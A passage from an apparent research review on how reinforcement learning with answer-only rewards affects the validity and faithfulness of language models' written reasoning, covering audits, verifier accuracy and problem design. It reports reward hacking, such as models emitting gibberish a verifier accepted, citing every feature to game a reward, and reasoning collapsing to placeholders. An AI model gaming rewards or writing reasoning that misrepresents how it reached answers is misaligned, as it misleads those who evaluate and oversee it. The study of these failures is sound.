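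Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning gives a reader enough to reach an answer. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow what remained to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers agree. It is lenient because a text can point clearly to an answer while omitting steps. It can also be too strict, because a sound argument may refer to "the given matrix" without copying it out.

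Neither measure tests validity. The table shows roughly how they, and a reliable judge of validity, should treat four solutions to the $7^{100}$ problem.

| Solution | Judge | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model derives the answer validly | Accepts | High | High |
| The model derives it from the false rule about powers | Rejects | High | High |
| The model recalls it, then writes a valid derivation | Accepts | Low | High |
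| The model recalls it, then writes something vague | Rejects | Low | Low |

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. The tasks included geometry, fractions, ciphers, sorting and matrix manipulation. Each run used GRPO with an outcome reward and 20,000 examples. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means that removing much of the reasoning hardly affected the answer.

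In those cases the text often shrank to a vague plan. On the matrix task, the model learned to name the required operations without carrying them out, while its accuracy improved. By the end of the same training, Llama3.2-3B's entire reasoning on a number puzzle called futoshiki was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions. Such cases also make it unlikely that CIR fell because the models spent more of each response checking their answers. In the smallest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, longer responses tended to have higher CIR.

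To test whether the reasoning improved accuracy, Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote reasoning were on average 5.3 points less accurate than those that did not. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the copies that wrote reasoning were 18 points more accurate. The two measures thus identify, at least roughly, the tasks on which written reasoning helps.

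CIR and SR did rise reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and SR generally rose in a seven-billion-parameter model. In the one test on competition mathematics, which used the hardest level of MATH, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent.

### Two ways to restore the reasoning

Tasks that scored high on either measure before training tended to score high on it afterward, especially for SR. Yu and colleagues therefore suspected that on the weaker tasks, the model rarely produced useful reasoning for RLVR to reinforce. They chose eight tasks on which both measures were near zero after training and collected worked explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the explanations, but not the final answers, before applying RLVR.

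As few as two examples made a difference. Without any, CIR fell during RLVR from about 0.1 to 0.05, and SR fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. With two or eight examples, CIR ended between 0.18 and 0.28 and SR between 0.45 and 0.5. With 64, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Using 512 raised SR further, to about 0.75, but not CIR. Accuracy leveled off near 30 percent without examples and ended at roughly 50 to 63 percent in the runs with more of them. The model could evidently use written reasoning on these tasks and benefit from it, but rewarding answers alone had not trained it to do so.

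The second remedy, which needs no outside examples, adds CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Yu and colleagues calculated CIR at only ten points in each response to save time. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other. Accuracy improved more slowly at first than with the outcome reward alone, but ended about the same. On tasks the model could hardly ever solve, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy.

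When training rewards a measure, a rise in that measure is weak evidence of better reasoning. For example, a model could raise SR just by copying the question into its response. Yu and colleagues still found an improvement after removing restatements of the question, and another model identified more concrete steps and calculations in the text. But the extra reward gives full credit to the false rule about powers, because the answer depends on that rule and a reader can follow it. The reward makes the answer depend more on the reasoning, which is a separate goal from making the reasoning valid.

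### An exact check outside mathematics

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the effect of answer rewards using a program that can grade reasons exactly. Their task is access control, not mathematics. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block a request, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model must state the decision and cite the features responsible for it. The ten features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

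The exact score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of necessary features that the model cites). If three features decide a case and a model cites those three and five others, its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8, and its exact score is 0.55.

Before training, a four-billion-parameter model scored 0.731 on rules held out of training. After 150 steps with the exact score as its reward, it scored 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, a mean of 0.871. With a reward for the decision alone, it scored 0.714. That drop is smaller than its margin of error, so the reasons probably changed little in quality. The model made the right decision almost every time from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. In a second implementation, where the decisions were also nearly always right, one run with decision rewards ended 0.094 below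 the run with exact rewards.

A poorly designed reward for the reasons produced worse results than no reward for them. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a reward that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the model learned to cite almost everything. By the end, its average reward on the unfamiliar rules was 0.940, while its exact score had dropped to 0.667. Rewards like SR may be open to the same problem, since they also check whether a text contains enough to reach the answer. By contrast, one run that used a language model to identify the cited features ended at 0.865, about as well as with the exact reward.

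### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether poor reasoning usually lost the reward. On Yu and colleagues' weakest tasks it did not, because the model could answer just as well without any reasoning. In the access-control task, the decision was right whatever reasons the model cited. On the easier DAPO problems, nearly every answer was correct after 180 steps. In all three cases, the reasoning could stay flawed or get worse without lowering the reward. In the logic problems, a model that lost track of the proof usually chose the wrong statement, and training with answer rewards produced mostly sound proofs.

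Problems must therefore be hard enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning, but not so hard that it never finds a valid solution and earns rewards only by luck. These limits depend on the starting model. Qwen2.5-32B had room to improve on AIME, the distilled model had already learned much of what it could from answer rewards, and Qwen2.5-3B needed a few worked examples before RLVR could improve its reasoning on matrices.

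The studies also measured different things. Wen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues checked validity, so their results bear directly on false positives. They found that the reasoning was improving or mostly sound, but that answer rewards had not removed all the invalid reasoning. A fall in CIR means that the answer depended less on the written reasoning, which may still have been valid, so it is compatible with either result. None of these studies measured both the validity of the reasoning and the answer's dependence on it in the same solutions.

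Yu and colleagues found that CIR more than doubled on MATH, although the benchmark dates from 2021 and other Qwen2.5 models had clearly memorized parts of it. This shows that memorized problems do not always behave like the study's weakest tasks, even though a model that remembers the answer does not need the derivation. The low starting accuracy of 11 percent suggests that the model could not recall most of the answers, or at least not in the required format. A simple check for other datasets would be to train a second copy of the model to answer without reasoning. If it does as well as the first, the outcome reward probably does little to improve the written argument.

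## How rigor audits measure the rate, and what they find

A program generated the logic problems in the previous section, so a theorem prover could check the proofs. Competition problems are written in ordinary language, so checking the reasoning behind correct answers usually means reading the solutions. A rigor audit does this for a sample to estimate the share of correct answers that are false positives, meaning that they rest on invalid reasoning.

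In 2022, Google researchers estimated that 8 percent of their model Minerva's correct answers on MATH came from invalid reasoning. A 2024 study put the share at about 20 percent. Both estimates predate the spread of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2025.

### How an audit works

Researchers first decide which solutions to read. A random sample of correct solutions would directly estimate the share that are false positives, but it might contain few of them. Ren and colleagues needed many examples of shortcuts to calibrate an automatic judge. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, then used a preliminary judge to flag possible shortcuts. They aimed to take 17 flagged and 17 unflagged solutions for each model and subject, but ended up with 107 flagged and 193 unflagged solutions in total. Because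 they oversampled flagged solutions, the sample alone cannot show how common shortcuts are.

Graders should not have information that might bias them. The experts received the solutions in random order, without the preliminary verdicts. The automatic judge received neither the reference answer nor any indication of whether the final answer was correct, since either might have made its grading stricter for solutions with wrong answers and more lenient for those with right ones.

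Graders also need written criteria. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions by Llama and Qwen models from 2024 for four kinds of fault: missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculation, and misunderstanding of a concept or of the problem. One Llama solution to an AIME problem is easy to judge. Its seven steps, each with a heading, describe plans to derive a formula, simplify it and calculate a ratio, but the model does none of this before giving the correct answer, 245.

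Other cases are less clear. The annotators were allowed to disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. Yet one published example of a false positive comes from a problem that asks only for the whole-number part of $\sqrt[3]{4} + \sqrt[3]{2} + 1$. The model calculated the sum as 3.318, when it is about 3.847, and correctly answered 3. The mistake did not affect the answer, so the example counts as a false positive only if the mistake is considered serious, and an audit's rate depends on many such judgments.

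Ren and colleagues refined their criteria by studying cases where the judge and the experts disagreed. Under the resulting rules, omitting a required step counts as skipping it even if the solution admits the omission, and citing an equation from a paper does not count as deriving it. An honest miscalculation does not count as a shortcut, nor does a search through all cases if the problem calls for one.

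PhD-level experts, eight of them in mathematics, labeled the solutions. Each solution had a single labeler, who later reviewed their own label. This review can catch slips but does not measure how often two experts would disagree. The experts also found that about 3 percent of the problems were defective, with a wrong reference answer or impossible conditions.

A calibrated model can then extend the audit to thousands of solutions. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labels to refine the judge's instructions and kept 120 for a final test. Their judge is a panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which flags a solution if at least two models classify it as a shortcut. No model judges its own solutions, so for those the other two have to agree. The panel matched the experts on 75 percent of the labeled solutions, a modest result given that a judge that never flagged anything would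 have matched them on 65 percent. The choice of models also affects the measured rate. On a shared sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26 percent, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46 percent.

Finally, auditors must choose which solutions to count in the denominator. The panel flagged 35.7 percent of all GPT-5.2 solutions, but 19.0 percent of those with a correct answer. The larger figure includes shortcuts that led to wrong answers, which an outcome reward would not have reinforced.

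### Shortcuts in 3,528 solutions

Ren and colleagues applied the panel to 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The problems came from competition-level collections and from Humanity's Last Exam. For comparison, they audited 603 solutions to easy problems from textbooks and the two lowest levels of MATH. The table gives the share of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, that the panel flagged.

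| Problems | All subjects | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 41.3% |

In mathematics, the rate for easy problems represents a single solution out of 200.

Part of the increase comes from the choice of models, because only strong models attempted the easy problems. When Ren and colleagues counted only the strongest current version from each model family, the shortcut rate for all subjects still rose with problem difficulty, from 2.2 to 16.1 to 26.3 percent.

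The table also may not cover all eleven models. Ren and colleagues say the two higher rates, 38.3 and 41.3 percent, cover all eleven, but the models' separate rates in mathematics average about 35 percent. The six models they audited first average 41 percent, so the rates by difficulty probably come from those six.

The figures for individual models combine competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam across the three subjects. The last column is the closest to a false-positive share.

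| Model | Correct answers | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
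| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

The two weakest models have the highest rates, but among the others, accuracy is only weakly related to the rate. GPT-5.2 answered fewer than half as many problems correctly as GPT-5.5, yet the panel flagged a similar share of each model's correct answers.

Small differences in the last column mean little. The three judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. When a solution came from one of them, both other judges had to flag it, while solutions from other models needed only two votes out of three. This probably lowers the judges' own rates, including Gemini's 8.2 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gave no response to 22.7 percent of the problems.

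Some answers counted as correct were wrong, because the answer checker accepted any number within 5 percent of the reference. If the reference were 809, every integer from 769 to 849 would pass. Some flagged solutions may therefore have wrong answers that the checker should have rejected.

### Newer versions of the same model

Ren and colleagues also compared successive versions of three model families on 289 shared problems. Each family had a single judge from outside it, so the rates can be compared within a family but not between families.

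| Family | Versions | Share of all solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

They conclude that current training reduces some shortcuts but doesn't eliminate them, and that a single new version can undo part of the progress. These rates again cover all solutions, and they differ when only solutions with correct answers are counted.

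In the main audit, the share of all solutions flagged rose from 20.9 percent for Opus 4.7 to 38.2 percent for Opus 4.8. Among correct answers, the share rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Multiplying these shares by accuracy shows that shortcuts that reached correct answers fell from 8.9 to 8.0 percent of all solutions, so the increase came entirely from shortcuts that ended in wrong answers.

The GPT models moved the other way. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the flagged share of all solutions fell from 35.7 to 22.0 percent, while the flagged share of correct answers rose from 19.0 to 21.0 percent. The panel's voting rule favors GPT-5.2, so that small rise may not be real. Still, there is no sign that invalid reasoning was much less common among GPT-5.5's correct answers. Because GPT-5.5 answered more problems correctly, flagged correct answers grew from about 4 to 10 percent of all solutions.

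### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds, because the panel missed shortcuts more often than it wrongly flagged clean solutions. Their error counts cover 293 of the 300 labeled solutions. The panel caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts the experts had confirmed (61 percent) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17 percent). It flagged 95 solutions in all, slightly fewer than the experts' 103.

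That balance depends on how common shortcuts are. Let p be the true share of shortcuts, c the catch rate and w the false-flag rate. The expected flagged rate is

$$f = cp + w(1-p)$$

With c = 0.61 and w = 0.17, the flagged share f is smaller than the true share p only when p exceeds about 30 percent. In the labeled sample, p is 35 percent, just above this threshold. If only 10 percent of solutions were shortcuts, the panel would flag about 21 percent, more than twice the true share.

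Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

$$p = \frac{f - w}{c - w}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

| Rate | Flagged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, all solutions | 37.4% | 46% |
| Competition, all solutions | 28.3% | 26% |
| Easy problems, all solutions | 2.2% | −33% |
| GPT-4.1, correct answers | 44.1% | 61% |
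| GPT-5.5, correct answers | 21.0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct answers | 8.2% | −19% |

A negative share is impossible, so the panel's error rates must vary across problems. If it had wrongly flagged 17 percent of clean solutions to easy problems, it would have flagged far more than 2.2 percent of the solutions to those problems. Its rate of false flags was lower there, probably because solutions to easy problems are simpler to judge.

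Ren and colleagues' labeled sample also distorts the error rates, because it contains too many solutions that looked suspicious to the preliminary judge. Clean solutions that look suspicious are likely to be wrongly flagged, and obvious shortcuts are likely to be caught. Both the false-flag rate and the catch rate are therefore probably lower among ordinary solutions to hard problems than in the sample.

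The panel did better in mathematics than in the other subjects. The published percentages imply that it caught 34 of 45 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 9 of 53 clean solutions. Correcting for these error rates changes the rate for competition problems from 38.3 percent to 36 percent and the rate for Humanity's Last Exam from 41.3 percent to 42 percent. The missed shortcuts and false flags nearly cancel, so the mathematics rates look more like rough estimates than lower bounds.

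Ren and colleagues offer better evidence in an appendix, using the preliminary judge. Their calculation takes the share of flagged solutions that experts confirmed as shortcuts (a) and the share of unflagged solutions that experts nevertheless called shortcuts (m):

$$p = af + m(1-f)$$

Oversampling flagged solutions does not distort this estimate, because a and m are each estimated within a single group. For the three models in the labeled sample, the correction raises the rate from about 13 to 22 percent in physics, from 21 to 38 percent in chemistry and from 31 to 37 percent in mathematics.

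This supports the claim that shortcuts are under-counted in physics and chemistry. The evidence is weaker in mathematics, where m is estimated from only 50 unflagged solutions, about 7 of which were shortcuts. With a sample that small, the true value of m could be anywhere from 7 to 26 percent. Using the published value of a for mathematics, the corrected rate is then between about 29 and 42 percent, which includes the original 31 percent.

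Neither correction can turn the range of 8.2 to 44.1 percent for correct answers into a false-positive share. The judge may err at a different rate on solutions with correct answers, and Ren and colleagues do not report that rate. The range also includes valid but unwanted methods, such as the search for six consecutive primes, and would include them even if the judge made no errors.

### A model trained on outcome rewards

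For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, annotators graded 403 solutions with correct answers from a model trained with RLVR. They judged 152 invalid, a false-positive share of 38 percent. This is the most direct estimate here of how much invalid reasoning remains after training on outcome rewards, though it covers only one small model. Yuan and colleagues did not select the problems for false positives, but their annotators were strict and counted errors that had no effect on the answer.

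The human labels also cover the second version of the model, which was trained with a reward for its reasoning. Across both versions, the false-positive share was 14 percent on MATH, 41 percent on AIME 2024, 45 percent on the AMC and 53 percent on OlympiadBench. The difficulty of the problems and how much proof they require probably explain these differences better than the size of the answer set does, since the AIME had a lower share than OlympiadBench even though its answers are limited to integers.

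Yuan and colleagues used the same labels to test Gemini-2.5-Pro as an automatic judge. The judge's instructions list the six types of error and include the reference answer, which the instructions for Ren and colleagues' panel omit.

| | Gemini accepted | Gemini flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Humans judged valid | 462 | 93 |
| Humans judged invalid | 9 | 295 |

The judge's reported F1 score is 0.90 for valid solutions and 0.85 for false positives. F1 combines the share of cases in a category that the judge finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct.

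The judge caught 97 percent of the false positives but also flagged 17 percent of the valid solutions. The annotators considered 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged valid, almost a quarter, although Yuan and colleagues write that it wrongly flags very few solutions. The judge's labels give an overall false-positive share of 45 percent, compared with 35 percent from the human labels. On MATH, the shares were 30 percent and 14 percent.

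On its labeled sample, Ren and colleagues' panel under-counts because it misses more shortcuts than it flags valid solutions by mistake. Gemini-2.5-Pro has almost the same false-flag rate but misses almost nothing, so it over-counts on its own sample. At these error rates, Gemini-2.5-Pro would under-count only if more than about 85 percent of correct solutions were false positives. Its raw rates are therefore usually too high, and the correction formula lowers them.

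### Leading models on 32 selected problems

Yuan and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on problems chosen to provoke false positives. They kept only problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. This left 32 problems. Each leading model wrote one solution to each problem, and people graded every solution that had a correct answer.

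| Model | False positives / correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 / 29 | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8 / 27 | 30% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 11 / 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 / 25 | 48% |

These shares do not apply to mathematics problems in general, because the selection favors problems whose answers are easier to reach than to prove. Stronger models may take the same shortcuts on these problems. The test does show that a stronger model does not always replace the small model's invalid argument with a valid one.

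The samples are also small, so the true share on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6 to 31 percent for GPT-5 and 30 to 67 percent for o4-mini. One of GPT-5's four false positives is the problem about two rectangles, which the annotators judged harshly. Without that problem, its share would be 3 out of 28, or 11 percent.

o4-mini tended to write very brief solutions, which sometimes made it hard for the annotators to assess the reasoning fully. Yuan and colleagues say this may have raised its rate. A model can reason at length before it answers and then show only a short summary. A grader who sees only the summary has no way to tell a step that the model left out of the text from one it never worked out.

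### Solutions that a program can check

A program can remove most of this uncertainty if it has an exact specification of what a valid solution must contain. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, which generates word problems in the style of grade-school mathematics. For each quantity in a problem, iGSM records which other quantities determine it.

In one of their problems, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 18 ilea (a part of the intestine) and 21 salivary glands. The task is to count the organs in the marsh, with all arithmetic done modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23). Each manatee has 18 + 21 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16, so the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which reduces to 14.

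The program checks that the solution defines every symbol before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step defines the quantity the problem asks for. Suppose a solution adds 18 to the number of manatees in the marsh instead of the number of salivary glands. Both are 21, so the answer is still 14, but the program rejects the solution. A tired human grader could easily miss this false positive. However, the program does not check whether a step uses the right operation.

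Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model of 124 million parameters from scratch to imitate valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The model never received a reward for correct answers, so reward hacking cannot have caused these false positives. They appeared because the problems were longer than those in training. Auditors who find false positives after RLVR therefore need to compare the model with its pre-RLVR version, or with a model trained another way, before they can attribute the false positives to the reward.

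At 23 operations, the model gave 750 correct answers with invalid reasoning. The program could not parse 352 of these solutions, and nearly all the others used the wrong quantities in some step. None contained an arithmetic error. Excluding the solutions that the program could not parse lowers the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning from 31.6 percent to about 20 percent.

Having only 23 possible answers made it easier for invalid reasoning to reach the correct one. Answering 0 every time would be right about 15 percent of the time, because a zero anywhere in a product makes the whole product zero. But if every wrong answer also came from invalid reasoning, such reasoning reached the correct answer about 30 percent of the time on problems with 23 operations, so lucky guesses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some mistakes, such as confusing two quantities that are both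 21, leave the answer unchanged.

In further experiments, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on deliberately corrupted solutions. One model, trained on problems paired with solutions to unrelated problems, correctly answered 82 percent of problems with up to 15 operations but never wrote a valid solution. A model trained to give only the answer scored 88 percent, so the irrelevant text did not help.

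The researchers also trained a model on solutions after shuffling the words in roughly the first tenth of each solution's sentences. This model learned to begin with a similar jumble and, like the other corrupted model, never wrote a valid solution. It still correctly answered 84 percent of problems with 20 operations, the same as the model trained on clean solutions, compared with 18 percent for the answer-only model. Both corrupted models have a false-positive share of 100 percent, but only the one trained on scrambled text needed its text to reach the answer. A rigor audit doesn't detect this difference because it measures only whether the text is valid, not whether it helps the model.

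### Smaller checks

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found false positives while checking whether training had enabled a model to solve new problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter models wrote their own solutions, and a teacher model trained with reinforcement learning scored every token, so the models did not receive outcome rewards directly.

The researchers looked for AIME problems that a trained model had solved at least once in 256 attempts and the original model had not. They reviewed nine of the trained models' derivations for such problems by hand and found three invalid, all on AIME 2025. Without the review, one of these lucky answers would have led them to count a problem as solvable only by the trained model.

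Three out of nine is not a general rate, because Cui and colleagues examined only problems where correct answers were rare. The formula for the false-positive share predicts the highest share on such problems.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a more favorable result in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*. They inspected a random sample of outputs by hand and found that valid reasoning generally supported most of the correct answers. They give neither the sample size nor a rate, but "most" is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' 38 percent.

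Deng and colleagues add that the pattern was particularly clear for larger values of k in Pass@k. This is surprising, since more attempts give a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Wang and colleagues found the opposite in their hand-graded audit, where the false-positive rate was substantially higher for Pass@k than for a single solution chosen by a reward model.

The highest rate comes from geometry. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026), GPT-5.4 reviewed one correct-answer solution to each of 195 problems without being told that the answers were correct. It judged 12 supported by the given facts, 181 refuted and 2 uncertain. A second model agreed with 33 of 34 verdicts in a follow-up check, and human reviewers agreed with all 20 they examined.

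The solutions came from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which solved only 24 percent of a larger set of hard problems on a single attempt. For each problem, Yue and Qu took the solution that another model, trained to predict correct answers, had scored highest, so they were not picking especially bad ones. That makes the result more striking, but it applies to a weak model on problems mostly beyond its ability.

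The model had learned from solutions selected for their correct answers. Like an outcome reward, this selection does not check the reasoning, so the training data may already have contained many false positives. Yue and Qu did not test whether this caused the high rate.

### Why the rates are not comparable

| Study | Solutions | Grader | What counts against a solution | Share of correct answers |
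|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva (2022) | Google's model on MATH | People | Invalid reasoning | 8% |
| Yuan and colleagues, small model | 4-billion-parameter model after RLVR, four benchmarks | People | Any invalid step, even a harmless one | 38% |
| Yuan and colleagues, leading models | Four models, 32 problems selected for false positives | People | The same | 14–48% |
| Ren and colleagues | Eleven models, hard problems in three sciences | Panel of three models | Shortcuts, including some valid ones | 8.2–44.1% |
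| Puduppully and colleagues | 124-million-parameter model without RLVR, artificial problems | Program | Any departure from the recorded quantities | 0.5–31.6% |
| Cui and colleagues | 1.5-billion-parameter models, nine derivations for rarely solved problems | People | Invalid derivation | 3 of 9 |
| Yue and Qu | Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, hard geometry | GPT-5.4 | A step that the given facts do not support | 93% |

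The studies count different things. Yuan and colleagues' annotators would reject the solution with the confused 21s, as would the program that checks iGSM solutions. Ren and colleagues' panel might well accept it, because an honest mistake is not a shortcut. Yuan and colleagues' annotators would accept an exhaustive search that proves its answer, but Ren and colleagues' panel could reject it if the problem called for a derivation.

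Rates also vary within a single study that uses one set of criteria. Wang and colleagues found that the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-72B rose with benchmark difficulty. On AIME problems, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Wang and colleagues graded only the solution that a reward model had picked from 256 attempts, whereas Yuan and colleagues graded every correct answer among four attempts. A reward model that scores careful solutions higher would lower the measured rate without changing how the model being tested reasons.

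## Harder-to-guess problems and stricter automatic checks

Comparing answers more exactly cannot remove false positives, because their final answers are correct. Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers and 38 of them rest on invalid reasoning, the share that Yuan and colleagues' annotators found. A checker that wrongly rejects 14 percent of correct answers accepts about 86 of the 100, and about 33 of those are false positives. A perfect checker accepts all 100, including the 38 false positives. False positives make up 38 percent of accepted answers in both cases, unless models write their answers differently when the reasoning is invalid.

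### How accurate the answer checkers are

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics training datasets. It scored them against GPT-4o's judgments of which answers matched the reference, and two people who reviewed a sample of those judgments nearly always agreed with them. The checkers' precision was at least 0.99, so at most one accepted answer in a hundred was wrong. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93. One checker rejected 45° because the reference was written as the equivalent π/4. On general science problems, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

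Rule-based checkers therefore make few errors that a model could exploit. Their main fault is rejecting correct answers, and fixing this helps a little. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 percent and made training take about a quarter longer. Gupta and Joshi cite a smaller gain, 0.8 points, from replacing a rule-based program with a far more accurate verifier.

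Cleaning the reference answers removes some wrong ones, but it too fails to catch lucky guesses, because they match the correct answer. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extracted the answers again from the written solutions in its datasets and kept only the problems where the new answer matched the original reference.

Training a verifier to compare answers more accurately can backfire. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small language model verifier, which raised its recall on answers that the rules had rejected from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. After about 450 steps of reinforcement learning with this verifier, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's ratings of the trained model's answers fell. That model had learned to submit a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier often accepted. Training with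 the fine-tuned verifier gained almost nothing over plain rules on one dataset (55.6 against 55.0 percent) and lost three points on another.

A different kind of verifier, which returns a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, gave rewards that stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. When Huang and colleagues tested both verifiers on fake answers made of empty symbols, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5 percent and the other accepted 0.2 percent.

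Before any fine-tuning, the small verifier model they started from accepted 23.6 percent of the same fake answers, yet the model in training did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover how. If so, a training run without reward hacking is weak evidence that a verifier will withstand a stronger model.

### Dropping guessable questions

Changing the problems can reduce false positives by lowering the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the correct answer. The simplest change is to discard questions with only a few possible answers. If a model validly solves one problem in ten and guesses blindly on the rest, false positives make up 82 percent of its correct answers on yes-or-no questions, and still 69 percent with four options and 47 percent with ten.

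Real models do better than blind guessing when they can see the options. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, took multiple-choice problems in mathematics and engineering whose answers are expressions, and removed the options. OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 57.2 percent and Qwen3-235B from 69.3 to 53.7 percent. (The paper's text gives smaller drops, because it compares the multiple-choice scores with an average over four benchmarks.)

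If a model given answer options can still solve every problem it solves without them, the options let o3 answer about 28 percent of the problems it otherwise fails, and Qwen3-235B about 34 percent. Random guessing among ten options would succeed 10 percent of the time. Some of the extra answers may be sound, since ruling out nine options proves the tenth if exactly one is correct. But in the example Aggarwal and colleagues print, Qwen3-235B worked backward from the options, and without them it made false assumptions and missed a valid case.

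Open-ended problems can be guessable too. To find them, a dataset builder can ask a model for each problem's final answer several times, without letting it write any reasoning, and drop the problem if any attempt is right. More attempts catch more guessable problems.

| Chance of guessing the answer | Problems that survive 8 attempts | Problems that survive 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | almost none |
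| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

Filtering with eight attempts removes the worst cases but keeps most of the problems that have a hit rate of 0.02, which is high enough for false positives to make up most of the rewards on a hard problem. Filtering with 64 attempts removes more of them, but Yuan and colleagues' test of their model's 64 most likely answers suggests that it might also discard half the dataset. It helps to remove memorized problems, but a filter this strict would also waste problems that the model can solve without writing out its reasoning.

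The filter can also miss guesses that a model makes after partial reasoning. Without written reasoning, a model may not be able to narrow the last three digits of $3^{2026}$ to 50 candidates, so the problem looks harder to guess than it is. The model's guesses will probably also improve during training, so the builder would have to run the filter again.

Another approach is to write problems whose answers are hard to guess. According to Ren and colleagues, the designers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, did this. A random guess has almost no chance of matching a nine-digit answer, but a solver can still get one from an unproved pattern. For example, the sum of the first 12,345 odd numbers is 152,399,025. A solver who notices that the first three sums are 1, 4 and 9 can guess that the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers is $n^2$ and get the right answer without proving anything.

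### Expressions in place of numbers

Aggarwal and colleagues built a training dataset, the Principia Collection, in which every answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write graduate-level problems on topics from standard subject lists in mathematics and physics. Filtering reduced the collection from 382,920 problems to 248,748.

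To test whether the answer format matters, the researchers generated two more datasets on the same topics, one with numerical answers and one with multiple-choice questions. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on each. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers eight benchmarks.

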